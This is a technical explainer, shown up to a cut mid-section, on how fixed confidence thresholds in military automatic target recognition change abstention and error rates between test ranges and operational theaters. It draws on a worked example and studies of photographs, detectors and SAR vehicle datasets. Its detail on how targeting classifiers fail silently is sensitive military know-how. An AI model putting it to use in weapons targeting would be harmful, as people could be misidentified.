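# Drift in abstention rates between test ranges and operational theaters

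## How a fixed threshold produces different abstention rates in different places

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds and names military objects in sensor data such as video, thermal images or radar images. Many ATR systems can abstain, which means they name nothing and pass the image to a human operator when their confidence in their best answer falls below a set threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using data from a test range, but armed forces then use the system in a theater, the region of actual operations, where the terrain, weather, sensor and enemy equipment may all be different.

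The system's abstention rate, the share of images it passes to the operator, can differ between the test range and the theater even when the software is unchanged. So can its error rate, the share of wrong answers among the images it does label. The abstention rate determines how much work reaches the operators, and the error rate determines how far anyone can rely on the labels that operators don't review. A unit in the field can count abstentions within hours, but counting errors requires knowing what each object really was, and that information may come late or never. How well the abstention rate indicates the error rate depends on what a threshold does.

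### From image to declaration

The basic ATR design has two stages, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook from the optics society SPIE. A prescreener searches the whole image for anything that stands out from its background. A classifier then discards the clutter and assigns each remaining object to a category. For one object the output might be "tank, 0.8", where 0.8 is the confidence score. Military testers say the system has "declared" the object a tank. The categories form a tree, so a system may declare a vehicle a tank without specifying the type, or declare it a T-72.

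Most current classifiers use a neural network that computes one raw number for each class on its list. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into positive fractions that add up to one. If the classes are tank, truck and armored personnel carrier, the fractions might be 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The classifier chooses the class with the largest fraction and usually uses that fraction as the confidence score.

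A score of 0.8 often does not mean an 80% chance of being right. According to the SPIE chapter, such estimates often assume that all classes are equally common and that the training data resemble the test data. Networks also tend to be overconfident on familiar material. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. On another 1,000 images from the same collection, the network's top score averaged 0.981, but it was right on 92.4% of them. A developer who wants at most 5% errors therefore cannot simply set the threshold at 0.95, and needs labeled images to find out which score corresponds to which error rate.

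### Coverage, abstention rate and selective error

A classifier with a threshold is a selective classifier. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define it as a pair of a classifier that names a class and a function that gives each answer a score s. The system outputs the class if s is at least the threshold τ (tau), and abstains otherwise. Three quantities describe the result. P stands for a share of cases, and the bar "|" means "among the cases where".

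- Coverage = P(s ≥ τ), the share of cases on which the system names a class. Military testers call it the declaration rate.
- Abstention rate = P(s < τ) = 1 − coverage.
- Selective error = P(wrong | s ≥ τ) = P(wrong and s ≥ τ) / P(s ≥ τ).

*Learn then Test* (2021) explains that a tester must compute the selective error only on the images that pass the threshold. A wrong guess that scores below the threshold takes some of the operator's time but does not add to the selective error.

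The abstention rate depends only on the distribution of scores, while selective error also depends on which answers are wrong. Suppose a system in a new place gives 10,000 images the same set of scores as on the range, but twice as many of its declared answers are wrong. The abstention rate stays the same and the selective error doubles. Suppose next that every score drops by 0.05 because the new images are slightly dimmer, but the answers don't change. The images keep the same order from most to least confident, but fewer of them reach τ, so the abstention rate rises. If the score ranks right answers above wrong ones reasonably well, the selective error falls.

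Neither case requires a change in the threshold or the formulas. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) keeps the same definitions of coverage and selective error for a changed environment, but takes the averages over the new population. A distribution shift is any difference between the data engineers used to tune a system and the data it processes in use.

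### Tuning the threshold on the range

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two targets an engineer can tune to. The engineer can set a maximum selective error and seek the greatest coverage within it, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest error. To set a threshold for 84% coverage, the engineer sorts the scores of a held-out calibration set and cuts at the 16th percentile, which requires no labels. The engineer has then chosen a 16% abstention rate, but that rate holds only while the scores keep the same distribution.

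Setting a threshold to meet an error limit takes more work, because a low error rate in a small sample may be luck. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv posed the problem for deep networks in the form that later work has kept. They sought the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose selective error stays below the limit with a stated probability. Gogulapati's procedure is a simple recent version.

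1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration label. Gogulapati used 21 candidates for each type of score, spread evenly through the scores of a separate set of images.
2. For each candidate, count the calibration images that pass and the errors among them. From these counts compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
3. Make the bound stricter to allow for the number of options under comparison, since a search through many thresholds is likely to turn up one that looks good by chance. Gogulapati compared five types of score at three sample sizes, which made 315 options in all.
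4. Among the candidates whose bound lies within the limit, take the one that lets the most images through.

With a 5% limit and 1,000 calibration images, the best-performing score accepted 846 images with 15 errors, an error rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 4.03%. On 10,000 fresh test images, the same threshold gave 84.8% coverage and a selective error of 2.05%. *Learn then Test* applies the same reasoning to ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with 5,000 calibration images and a 15% limit.

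The size of the calibration set also affects the abstention rate. When Gogulapati used only 250 calibration images for the same network and the same 5% limit, the bound was looser, so the procedure set a more cautious threshold and abstention on the test images came to 29% instead of 15%. An abstention rate measured on a range therefore depends partly on how many labeled images the testers had.

The number of images can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The statistics assume independent draws, but consecutive frames of one recording are far from independent. For this reason, Patel and Jung (2026) treat a whole recorded sequence as one unit in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, their study of car detection by laser scanner. The same problem arises at a range where aircraft make repeated passes over the same dozen vehicles.

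Even a perfect calibration is valid only for the population the calibration data came from. Gogulapati's guarantee applies to images from the same source as the calibration set. For operational systems, the SPIE chapter states that there is "no assurance" that a particular threshold will produce a specified performance on new data.

### A worked example: the range and two theaters

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally. Suppose a system must keep its selective error below 5%. On the test range, 80% of the images are easy, with vehicles in the open at familiar angles. The system declares 95% of these and gets 2% of its declarations wrong. The other 20% are hard, with vehicles partly behind trees. The system declares 40% of these and gets 15% of its declarations wrong.

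For any mix of groups, coverage is the average of the groups' coverages, weighted by how common each group is. Selective error needs one more step, because a group contributes to it only through the images that the system declares:

selective error = Σ (share × coverage × error) / Σ (share × coverage)

On the range, coverage is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84, so the abstention rate is 16%. Wrong declarations make up 0.76 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.0272 of all images. Dividing this by the coverage of 0.84 gives a selective error of 3.2%, and the system passes.

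Theater A is wooded. The system behaves on easy and hard images exactly as it did on the range, but 30% of the images are easy and 70% are hard. Coverage falls to 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565. The abstention rate is 43.5%, and the selective error is 0.0477 / 0.565, or 8.4%.

Theater B has the same mix of easy and hard scenes as the range, but one object in ten is a new enemy vehicle absent from the training data. It resembles a known vehicle closely enough that the system declares it 90% of the time, and 60% of those declarations are wrong. Coverage is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.846, so the abstention rate is 15.4%. Wrong declarations make up 0.90 × 0.0272 + 0.09 × 0.60 = 0.0785 of all images, so the selective error is 9.3%.

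| Per 10,000 images | Range | Theater A | Theater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 8,400 | 5,650 | 8,460 |
| Passed to the operator | 1,600 | 4,350 | 1,540 |
| Wrong declarations | 272 | 477 | 785 |
| Abstention rate | 16.0% | 43.5% | 15.4% |
| Selective error | 3.2% | 8.4% | 9.3% |

The selective error rises to well over twice its range value in both theaters, but the problem is easy to notice only in theater A, where the operators' workload nearly triples. In theater B the abstention rate falls slightly, so a commander who watched only that number would think the system was doing a little better than on the range.

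Theater A is a pure mix shift, meaning that only the proportions of easy and hard conditions have changed. Under any mix, the abstention rate in this example must lie between 5% (all easy images) and 60% (all hard images), and the selective error between 2% and 15%. Patel and Jung derive the corresponding result for their own error measure, an average over frames. A threshold that meets the limit separately in every condition meets it under every mix, provided that each condition looks the same in operation as it did in the recordings. The system in the example did not meet the limit on hard images, where its error rate was 15%. Its 3.2% average on the range concealed this, but a report broken down by condition would have shown it before deployment.

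Theater B has no such safeguard because the range data contain no group for the new vehicle. The new vehicle's effect on the abstention rate depends on how often the system declares it compared with everything else. If the system declared the new vehicle 84% of the time, the same rate as for everything else, the abstention rate would not change, no matter how many new vehicles arrived or how many of them the system mislabeled.

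When shown an object it has never seen, a network could plausibly declare a known class 90% of the time. Researchers at first commonly assumed that unknown objects would score low enough for a threshold to catch them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that this proved insufficient, partly because the space of possible unknown objects is so large and partly because some images score high although they belong to no known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) traces the high scores to softmax. Softmax scores must add up to one, so they measure only which known class fits best. An unfamiliar tank may fit "T-72" poorly but every other class far worse, and its score for "T-72" will then be close to one.

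Chen and colleagues tested this on photographs of aircraft, using 50 variants included in the classifier's training and 50 that were not. With a threshold of 0.9, an older network accepted 48% of the photographs of unknown variants as known aircraft. A stronger modern network accepted 87%, although it was far better at naming the known variants.

These percentages cover only the unknown objects with high scores, which are the worst cases. In a similar test on bird species by the same authors, the system accepted 16% of all unknown birds. If the system in theater B declared the new vehicle at that rate, the abstention rate would rise to 22.8% and the selective error would reach only 4.4%, within the requirement. The silent failure in theater B thus depends on the new vehicle closely resembling a known one. This is a reasonable worry with military equipment, because a new model often shares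 a hull or chassis with an old one.

The 60% error figure also depends on the system having broad labels, such as "tank" and "armored personnel carrier", so that the new vehicle belongs to a listed class and the system sometimes identifies that class correctly. Liang and colleagues point out that a classifier with a closed list of labels is always wrong about an object that belongs to none of them. If the system in theater B had to name exact vehicle types, every one of its declarations on the new vehicle would be wrong. The selective error would then be 13.5%, while the abstention rate would still be 15.4%.

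### Sources of shift and their likely effects

ATR testers call the factors that affect performance "operating conditions". The SPIE chapter's list includes the target (damage, moving parts), the sensor (type, spectral band, angle of view), the environment (background, clutter, atmosphere) and interactions between them, such as a vehicle beside a tree line. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) adds changes in resolution, new target categories and electronic jamming.

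Each factor's effect on the two rates depends on how it changes the scores and the answers. Patel and Jung distinguish several ways a fixed threshold can come to exceed its error limit. The scores of right and wrong answers may overlap more than before. Wrong answers may become more common while the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same. Or all the scores may move up or down together, so that the threshold falls at a different point in their distribution. They also include a change in how errors spread over frames, which matters only for error rates averaged frame by frame. The table applies this reasoning to the main differences between a range and a theater. Its entries are expectations, and experiments show exceptions.

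| Source of shift | What changes | Abstention rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | More clutter and more partly hidden vehicles | Usually rises | Rises |
| Weather | Lower contrast, more noise, spurious returns | Often rises, but can stay flat | Rises |
| Sensor | Scores move together, up or down | Either direction | Either direction |
| Viewing geometry | Vehicles appear at angles missing from the training data | Rises, unless the view resembles another class | Rises |
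| New enemy equipment | Objects outside the training data | Little change if they resemble a known class | Rises, sometimes steeply |
| Mix of targets | Proportions of easy and hard classes | Either direction | Usually the same direction as abstention |

A change in terrain comes closest to the case of theater A, at least when the range data included some woods or buildings. If the range was open desert and the theater is a city, nobody has measured the kind of hard images the theater contains, and the limits on a mix shift no longer apply.

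Weather can change how many errors a detector makes with little effect on its scores. Patel and Jung found that in rain the share of wrong detections grew, but the typical scores of both right and wrong detections hardly changed.

A change of sensor has the least predictable effect, because it can alter every image in the same way. The change may be as large as a new radar band or as small as dead insects on the window in front of an infrared camera, an example from the SPIE chapter. If all the scores fall, operators receive more images, but the declared labels may be as accurate as before. If the scores rise, the system labels images that the threshold was meant to hold back, so the abstention rate falls and the selective error grows.

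Viewing geometry matters most for radar, since a small change in viewing angle can greatly alter a vehicle's radar signature. The signature from an unfamiliar angle may match no stored class well, so the score drops and the system abstains. It may instead happen to match the wrong class, which has the same effect as the new vehicle in theater B.

The mix of targets affects the classifier's performance as well as the weights in the formula. According to the SPIE chapter, designers build assumptions about how common each class is into the classifier, deliberately or not, and it performs best when those assumptions hold. A classifier trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks will call too many objects tanks in a place where nearly everything on the road is a truck, and each of those errors may carry a high score.

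In a real theater, several of these changes can happen together, and their effects on the abstention rate can cancel out. If the system from the example moved to open country where 90% of the scenes with known vehicles are easy, that change alone would lower its abstention rate to 10.5%. Suppose one object in ten is again a new vehicle, but this one looks odd enough that the system declares it only 34.5% of the time, and 60% of those declarations are wrong. The abstention rate is then 16.0%, the same as on the range, but the selective error is 4.9%, which is 50% higher than on the range and just within the limit.

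## Experiments that carry a fixed threshold to new data

The worked example used invented theaters, but researchers have made similar comparisons with real images by tuning a system on one collection and testing it on another. The experiments in this section use photographs, medical scans, satellite images and road scenes. The next section covers experiments on radar images of vehicles.

Most of this research reports results as a risk-coverage curve. To draw one, a researcher runs the classifier on labeled images, sorts its answers from most to least confident, and plots the selective error against the coverage at every possible threshold. A system in use has one threshold, which corresponds to one point on the curve.

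A researcher with labeled images from a new place can keep the old threshold and record the resulting coverage and selective error. Only this method shows what a fielded system would do, but most researchers instead draw a new curve from the new labels. That curve shows what the system could achieve if someone chose the threshold again using those labels, which a unit that has just arrived in a theater cannot do. In the earlier case where dimmer images lower every score equally, the curve doesn't change, but keeping the old threshold sends many more images to the operators.

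### Frozen thresholds on medical and satellite images

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) fixed the threshold and tested it on 12 sets of small images. Their networks estimate a number instead of naming a class, for example the number of cells in a microscope picture, and give an interval with each estimate. The researchers adjusted the intervals until exactly 90% of them contained the true number on validation images, which were kept out of training. An interval that misses the true number counts as an error, like a wrong label, so the error rate should be 10%.

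One of their abstention rules measures how unusual an image is. The network reduces each image to a list of 512 numbers, and the researchers fitted a mixture of four bell-shaped clusters to the lists from the training images. The farther a new image lies from these clusters, the higher its uncertainty. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of uncertainty on the validation data, so that the system would abstain on 5% of those images, and applied the same threshold to the test data.

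| Test data | Abstention rate | Error if the system answers everything | Error on the cases it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, no shift | about 5% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Cell counts, wider range than in training | about 46% | about 46% | about 11% |
| Heart scans, larger volumes than in training | about 29% | about 27% | about 25% |

The abstention rate rose steeply in both shifted tests. On the cell images, the additional abstentions kept the error close to its target. On the heart scans, the system abstained on 29% of the images, but its error fell by only two percentage points.

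The table also implies how often the rejected answers were wrong. About 87% of the intervals for the rejected cell images would have missed the true number. For the rejected heart scans, the figure is only about a third, not much worse than the 25% for the accepted ones. A jump in the abstention rate can therefore mean that the system is filtering out most of its errors, or that it is discarding good and bad answers almost alike.

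The rule kept the error near its target on all six synthetic datasets in the benchmark, including the cell images, but brought only marginal improvements on the six real ones, including the heart scans. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that such a simple description of the training images may not be enough for real images.

Two of the real datasets consist of overhead images. In one, networks estimated a region's wealth from satellite images, and the test images came from different African countries than the training images. Without abstention, five common methods missed the true value 11% to 18% of the time, not far from the target. In the other, networks trained on aerial images of two dense American cities measured the area of buildings in a more rural part of Europe, where even the best of the five methods missed about 19% of the time. The researchers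 think the African countries probably differed less from one another than the two continents did. In a separate test, they widened the range of cell counts in stages, and the error grew with each stage.

### Why abstention stops removing errors

Abstention reduces errors only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot measure how well a selective classifier meets this condition by comparing it with an ideal one, which has the same accuracy but never gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. Let a be the share of all images that the classifier would label correctly if it had to label every one, and let c be the coverage. The accuracy of the ideal system on the images it declares is then

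- 1 if c ≤ a, because there are enough right answers to fill the whole declared set;
- a / c if c > a, because the system has to declare some wrong answers as well.

Suppose the system in the worked example would label 90% of the range images correctly if it could not abstain. An ideal system with the same accuracy and the same 84% coverage would make no errors. The real system had a selective error of 3.2%, so it fell 3.2 percentage points short of the ideal. At 95% coverage, even the ideal system would be right on only 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7% of its declarations.

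Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap measured in a test is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of five parts.

1. *Noise in the data.* Some images don't contain enough information to settle the label, such as a vehicle only a few pixels wide. Even the best possible classifier gets some of these wrong.
2. *Limits of the model.* A network that is too simple to represent the best decision rule makes errors that a larger one would avoid.
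3. *Ranking.* Let q be the probability that the classifier's answer on a given image is right. The ranking part is the average of q over the images the ideal system would declare, minus the average of q over the images the real system declares. It is zero if the scores put the images in order of q.
4. *Sampling.* A test on n images gives an uncertain result, and the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
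5. *Training flaws and shift.* Training rarely finds the best version of a network, and the new data may differ from the old. To limit the effect of shift, the proof takes a family of functions of the data and finds the one whose average differs most between the old data and the new.

The sum is only an upper limit, and its parts affect one another, so it can't be used to calculate what percentage of the errors comes from shift. It does explain why some repairs achieve little. A common correction for overconfident scores divides all the raw class numbers by a constant before applying softmax. This leaves the images in almost the same order, so the ranking part hardly changes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that this correction made the scores much better as probabilities but left the gap about as large as before. Averaging five separately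 trained networks, which does reorder the images, reduced the gap the most.

To study shift, they tested networks on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted at five levels of severity. They also used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. As the shift grew, the system's accuracy at each coverage fell farther below the ideal. The ideal already allows for the classifier's lower accuracy on the new data, so the wider gap means the scores had also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same analysis forms a chapter of Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), so the thesis and the paper count as one piece of evidence.

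These results come from curves redrawn on the shifted data. The gap at 84% coverage, for example, is measured at the threshold that accepts 84% of the new images. A threshold carried over from the old images might accept 60% or 95% of the new ones, and the gap does not indicate which.

### How much of the loss comes from the classifier

A system that has to keep its original error rate must abstain more when its accuracy drops or its ranking gets worse. Cattelan and Silva (2023) measured the combined effect on ResNet-50, a widely used network, in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. ResNet-50 labeled 80.84% of their ImageNet test photographs correctly when it answered every time. On copies corrupted at the second of five severity levels, its accuracy fell to 58.90%, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. To get back to 80.84% on the images it labeled, it could label only 52.3% of the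 corrupted copies, so its abstention rate had to rise from zero to 47.7%.

The formula for the ideal system gives the lowest abstention rate that any confidence score could achieve. With perfect ranking, the network would reach its old accuracy at a coverage of 0.5890 / 0.8084 = 72.9%, which means abstaining on 27.1% of the images. More than half of the 47.7% is therefore due to the classifier's lower accuracy, and the remaining 20 points or so are due to imperfect ranking. The pattern is similar on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating the original collection procedure. The network's accuracy there was 69.77%, and it had to abstain on 23.8% of the images to reach its old accuracy. Perfect ranking would have reduced that rate only to 13.7%.

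Cattelan and Silva reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that some very accurate ones had poor confidence scores. One of these could not reach a 2% selective error at any threshold. They replaced its confidence score with one computed from the same raw class outputs by subtracting their average, dividing by a measure of their overall size, and taking the largest result. They tuned the size measure on labeled images from the original collection. With the new score, the classifier could reach a 2% selective error at 55.3% coverage.

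After this repair, a classifier's accuracy almost completely determined how well it performed with abstention. On shifted images, every classifier's ranking became worse, but by about as much as expected from its drop in accuracy. This agrees with the widening gap that Rabanser and Papernot found, since classifiers that make more errors also tend to have scores that separate those errors less well. The new score still helped under shift, lowering the necessary abstention rate for ResNet-50 on the corrupted photographs from 47.7% to 41.4%.

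However, Cattelan and Silva needed the labels of the shifted images to find these abstention rates. A fielded ResNet-50 would have kept its original threshold, which was low enough to accept every original photograph. With that threshold, it would also have labeled every corrupted image, with an abstention rate of zero and an error rate of 41.1%.

### Better scores and their limits

If the classifier is not retrained, a better score can reduce only the ranking part of the loss. Liang and colleagues propose using the margin, the difference between the two largest logits (the classifier's raw numbers for each class), as the score. One reason is that multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant, which leaves every answer unchanged, can change how softmax scores rank the images but not how margins rank them.

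They compared the two scores on test sets that mix original and shifted images, and summarized each curve by its average selective error over a range of coverage levels. The ImageNet results in the table are for EVA, a highly accurate network. The wildlife photographs come from iWildCam, where some test images show places absent from the training data.

| Test images | Softmax, coverage up to 10% | Margin, coverage up to 10% | Softmax, all levels | Margin, all levels |
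|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and corrupted copies | 4.5% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet and objects of unlisted classes | 13.1% | 1.0% | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Wildlife at old and new locations | 1.4% | 1.8% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

The second row shows how badly softmax scores can fail with unlisted objects. As coverage approached zero, the selective error rose almost to the error rate with no abstention, so a very strict threshold would have been hardly any safer than none. The margin corrects this, but it helps most at coverage of 10% or less, where operators would have to handle at least nine images in ten. Over all coverage levels, the improvement is about one percentage point.

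On the wildlife photographs, neither score was clearly better. Adding new locations also did little harm. The average error with softmax was 10.0% on the old locations alone and 10.1% with the new ones included. A change of place thus does not always damage a selective classifier, although Liang and colleagues redrew the curves for this test too. They leave the choice of a threshold to future work.

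Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a theorem in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For each image x, let p_c(x) be how common such images are among the classifier's correct answers, and p_w(x) how common they are among its wrong ones. The lemma implies that the best possible score is the ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

A threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones. Nobody knows the two quantities exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate them from the training images.

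1. Run the classifier on the training images and store the network's internal description of each, in one group for right answers and another for wrong answers.
2. For a new image, find its nearest neighbors in each group, typically 25 to 50 of them.
3. Give the image a high score if its neighbors in the first group are much closer than those in the second.
4. Add the margin, scaled so that neither score dominates the other.

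They tested this combination with a version of CLIP, a network trained on images together with their captions, using ImageNet and six shifted collections. The selective error, averaged over all coverage levels and all seven test sets, was 8.4% with a softmax score, 5.7% with the margin and 5.0% with the combination. The improvement over the margin was smaller for EVA, where the error fell from 4.1% to 4.0% on four test sets. On reviews from new Amazon customers, the error was 13.6% with the best combination and 13.9% with softmax alone.

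The lemma gives the best score only if the two quantities describe the conditions where the system operates. Heng and Soh estimate them from the training set, so the score for an image unlike anything in either group is based on distant neighbors. Their test sets, like those of Liang and colleagues, mix original and shifted images. A score may do well on such a mixture partly because it ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones, which is of little use in a theater where almost every image is unfamiliar. Neither study reports the coverage or selective error that a threshold chosen on the original data would produce on the new data.

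### Detectors that miss objects without abstaining

The systems described so far receive one image at a time and either answer or abstain. An object detector must find the objects in a scene as well as name them. It proposes many boxes, each with a score, and deletes those below the threshold. A deleted box does not go to an operator, so a real object with a low score is lost. The prescreener in a target recognition system can lose objects in the same way.

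Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested how a fixed threshold performs when conditions change. They ran YOLOv8x, a common detector, on BDD100K, a large collection of road scenes, and set the threshold on clear daytime images so that the detector would miss at most 20% of the objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Thresholds set on night images brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

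They also set a single threshold for a mix of images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. The miss rate in fog was 25.1%, and it exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. The average across weather types hid the result for fog, the worst of them, just as the average on the range in the worked example hid the errors on hard images.

In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) trained detectors on road scenes from nuImages, tuned a threshold for each class of object on validation images from the same source, and applied those thresholds unchanged to 45,000 road scenes from BDD100K. Taylor and colleagues cite the result for one of these detectors, a variant of Faster R-CNN. It missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its detections were false. A box had to overlap an object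 by only 10% to count as a match, so inaccurate boxes explain few of the misses.

Nearly seven in eight of this detector's detections were correct, so someone who checked only its output might have concluded that it was working well. Missed objects do not appear in the output, and a person has to search the original images to count them. Not all of the 58.1% is due to the new data, because the detector would have missed some objects on nuImages as well. Still, the result shows that a system can miss most of the objects present while the error rate among those it declares looks acceptable.

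Oksuz and colleagues also let their detectors abstain on a whole image and pass it to a human. The system averages the uncertainty of the image's three most confident detections and rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold. To tune the threshold without any unfamiliar images, they blacked out the known objects in the validation images and used those images instead.

With a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday objects, the uncertainty measure rose with the severity of corruption, and the detector was less accurate on images with higher uncertainty. A photograph of a house number had higher uncertainty than a familiar scene in 99.8% of random pairs. For everyday scenes that contained only unlisted objects, the figure was 83.7%, which fits the evidence from aircraft photographs that unknown objects are hardest to catch when they resemble known ones.

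This kind of abstention offers limited protection against missed objects because the rule uses only the most confident detections. An image of a road scene with three clearly visible cars passes even if the detector has missed every pedestrian.

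## Vehicle recognition when the scene or viewing angle changes

A move to a new theater almost always changes the ground around a target and the angles from which aircraft view it. Researchers have studied both changes with radar images of vehicles, which are closer to military data than photographs or medical scans are. In most of these studies, the network has to classify every image, and the researchers report its accuracy. Only a few studies record how often a system rejects an image. Accuracy alone gives at most a lower limit on the abstention rate.

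### How a radar image of a vehicle forms

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from microwave echoes. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes received along its path into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. SAR works at night and through cloud. The images look little like photographs. Corners and edges that reflect the pulses straight back appear as bright points, smooth surfaces that reflect them away appear dark, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers the image.

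Two angles largely determine where the bright points fall. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points, and the azimuth is the direction from which it views the vehicle, measured around a full circle. The surroundings also affect the image. A building can hide a vehicle in its radar shadow. Layover, in which the top of a tall object appears displaced toward the radar, can make a tree behind a vehicle cover it.

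### The MSTAR benchmark

The standard test for recognizing vehicles in SAR images is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA produced in the 1990s. It contains 14,557 images of ten vehicles, including a T-72 tank, several armored carriers and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR, that most of its public images come from a single grassy location, and that most have a depression angle of 15 or 17 degrees.

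In the standard operating condition, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15. Modern networks get about 99% right. The extended operating conditions are harder, and Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, describe them as an attempt to reflect real battlefields. These conditions include other depression angles, turned turrets and other moving parts, different equipment on the same type of vehicle, and vehicles partly hidden by other objects. The MSTAR program planned to handle them with software that predicts a vehicle's radar signature from a physical model and adjusts the prediction to the situation. Keydel and colleagues warned that a system that compares new images with measured examples can handle only the conditions in its reference data. A neural network trained on measured images has much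 the same weakness.

In the most common extended test, the network trains on three of the vehicles at 17 degrees and is tested at 30 and 45. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) found an average accuracy of 98.15% at 30 degrees and 76.32% at 45, though one method reached 91.72% at 45. These tests change the viewing angle but keep the vehicles on much the same kind of ground.

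### How much of the score comes from the background

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested whether ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on photographs, could identify vehicles without seeing them. Shaya cropped each MSTAR image to 128 by 128 pixels and blacked out the central 96 by 96, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. After training on these frames, the network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

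Shaya credits the idea to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using ground clutter that the training and test images share. Nobody has published enough about the flights that collected the images to explain exactly why the vehicle can be identified from the clutter.

A network that saw only the central square, with the surroundings blacked out, scored 98.5%. A network can therefore score well from the vehicle alone and, to a large extent, from the ground alone, so a result of 99% on whole images does not show which it used. When Belloni and colleagues, whom Shaya also cites, removed the clutter from the test images, the accuracy of a network trained on whole images fell from 98% to 33%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the edited images were unfamiliar to the network, but it suggests that networks rely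 on the ground when they can.

If the scores on the range are high partly because the network recognizes the range, a threshold tuned there depends on a clue that will be absent in the theater.

### A change of scene

ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection from China's National University of Defense Technology, allows a direct test. Liu and colleagues flew a radar drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and uses 97,375.

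The official scene test trains a network on images from sandstone and bare soil, where little surrounds the vehicles, and tests it on images from the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya ran this test with whole images, with the vehicle blacked out, and with everything except the vehicle's immediate area blacked out. Shaya trained and tested a separate network on each kind of image. Random guessing among the 40 vehicle types would be correct 2.5% of the time.

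| Input | Accuracy on new images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The background helped a little on the training scenes but did harm in new ones, where accuracy rose by eight percentage points when Shaya removed it. The gain appeared in all three new scenes and was smallest in the woodland.

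The background explains only part of the failure, however, because even the vehicle-only network lost 64 points when the scene changed. One reason is that the new scenes alter the image of the vehicle itself, as buildings put it in shadow and trees lie over it. Another is that roughly two-thirds of the vehicle-only input was still not vehicle, since the input was 80 pixels square and the median box around a vehicle measured 45. A tighter mask might raise the 30.8%, but it would also cut off shadows that help identify the vehicle.

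Training on more radar data did not solve the problem. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network trained on about 180,000 SAR images before being adapted to a particular task. In Shaya's test, it identified 16.8% of vehicles correctly in the new scenes, fewer than ConvNeXt, and it was better than ConvNeXt at naming vehicles from the background alone in the standard tests. Liu and colleagues found that SARATR-X scored higher in new scenes, with 19.5% to ConvNeXt's 16.5%, so these results don't settle which network is better. The best of the ten methods Liu and colleagues tested reached 33.6%, and its training included the extra task of separating the vehicle from its surroundings.

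In the same benchmark, changes in the sensor reduced accuracy less than changes in scene or angle. ConvNeXt classified 96.0% of images correctly when the training and test images came from the same mixture of conditions. Its accuracy was 88.4% when the radar moved to a higher frequency band and 83.1% when the polarization, the orientation of the radio waves, changed. But when the training images covered only one-sixth of the azimuths around the vehicle, its accuracy on images from the other azimuths was 21.1%. The comparison is rough because the tests also differ in the amount of training data.

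### A change of viewing angle

Shaya removed that uncertainty for depression angle by holding the amount of training data fixed. Shaya trained each network on 230 images of each vehicle type, taken at one, two or three of the four available angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees), and tested it at the remaining angles. Three networks were trained for each of the 14 combinations of training angles.

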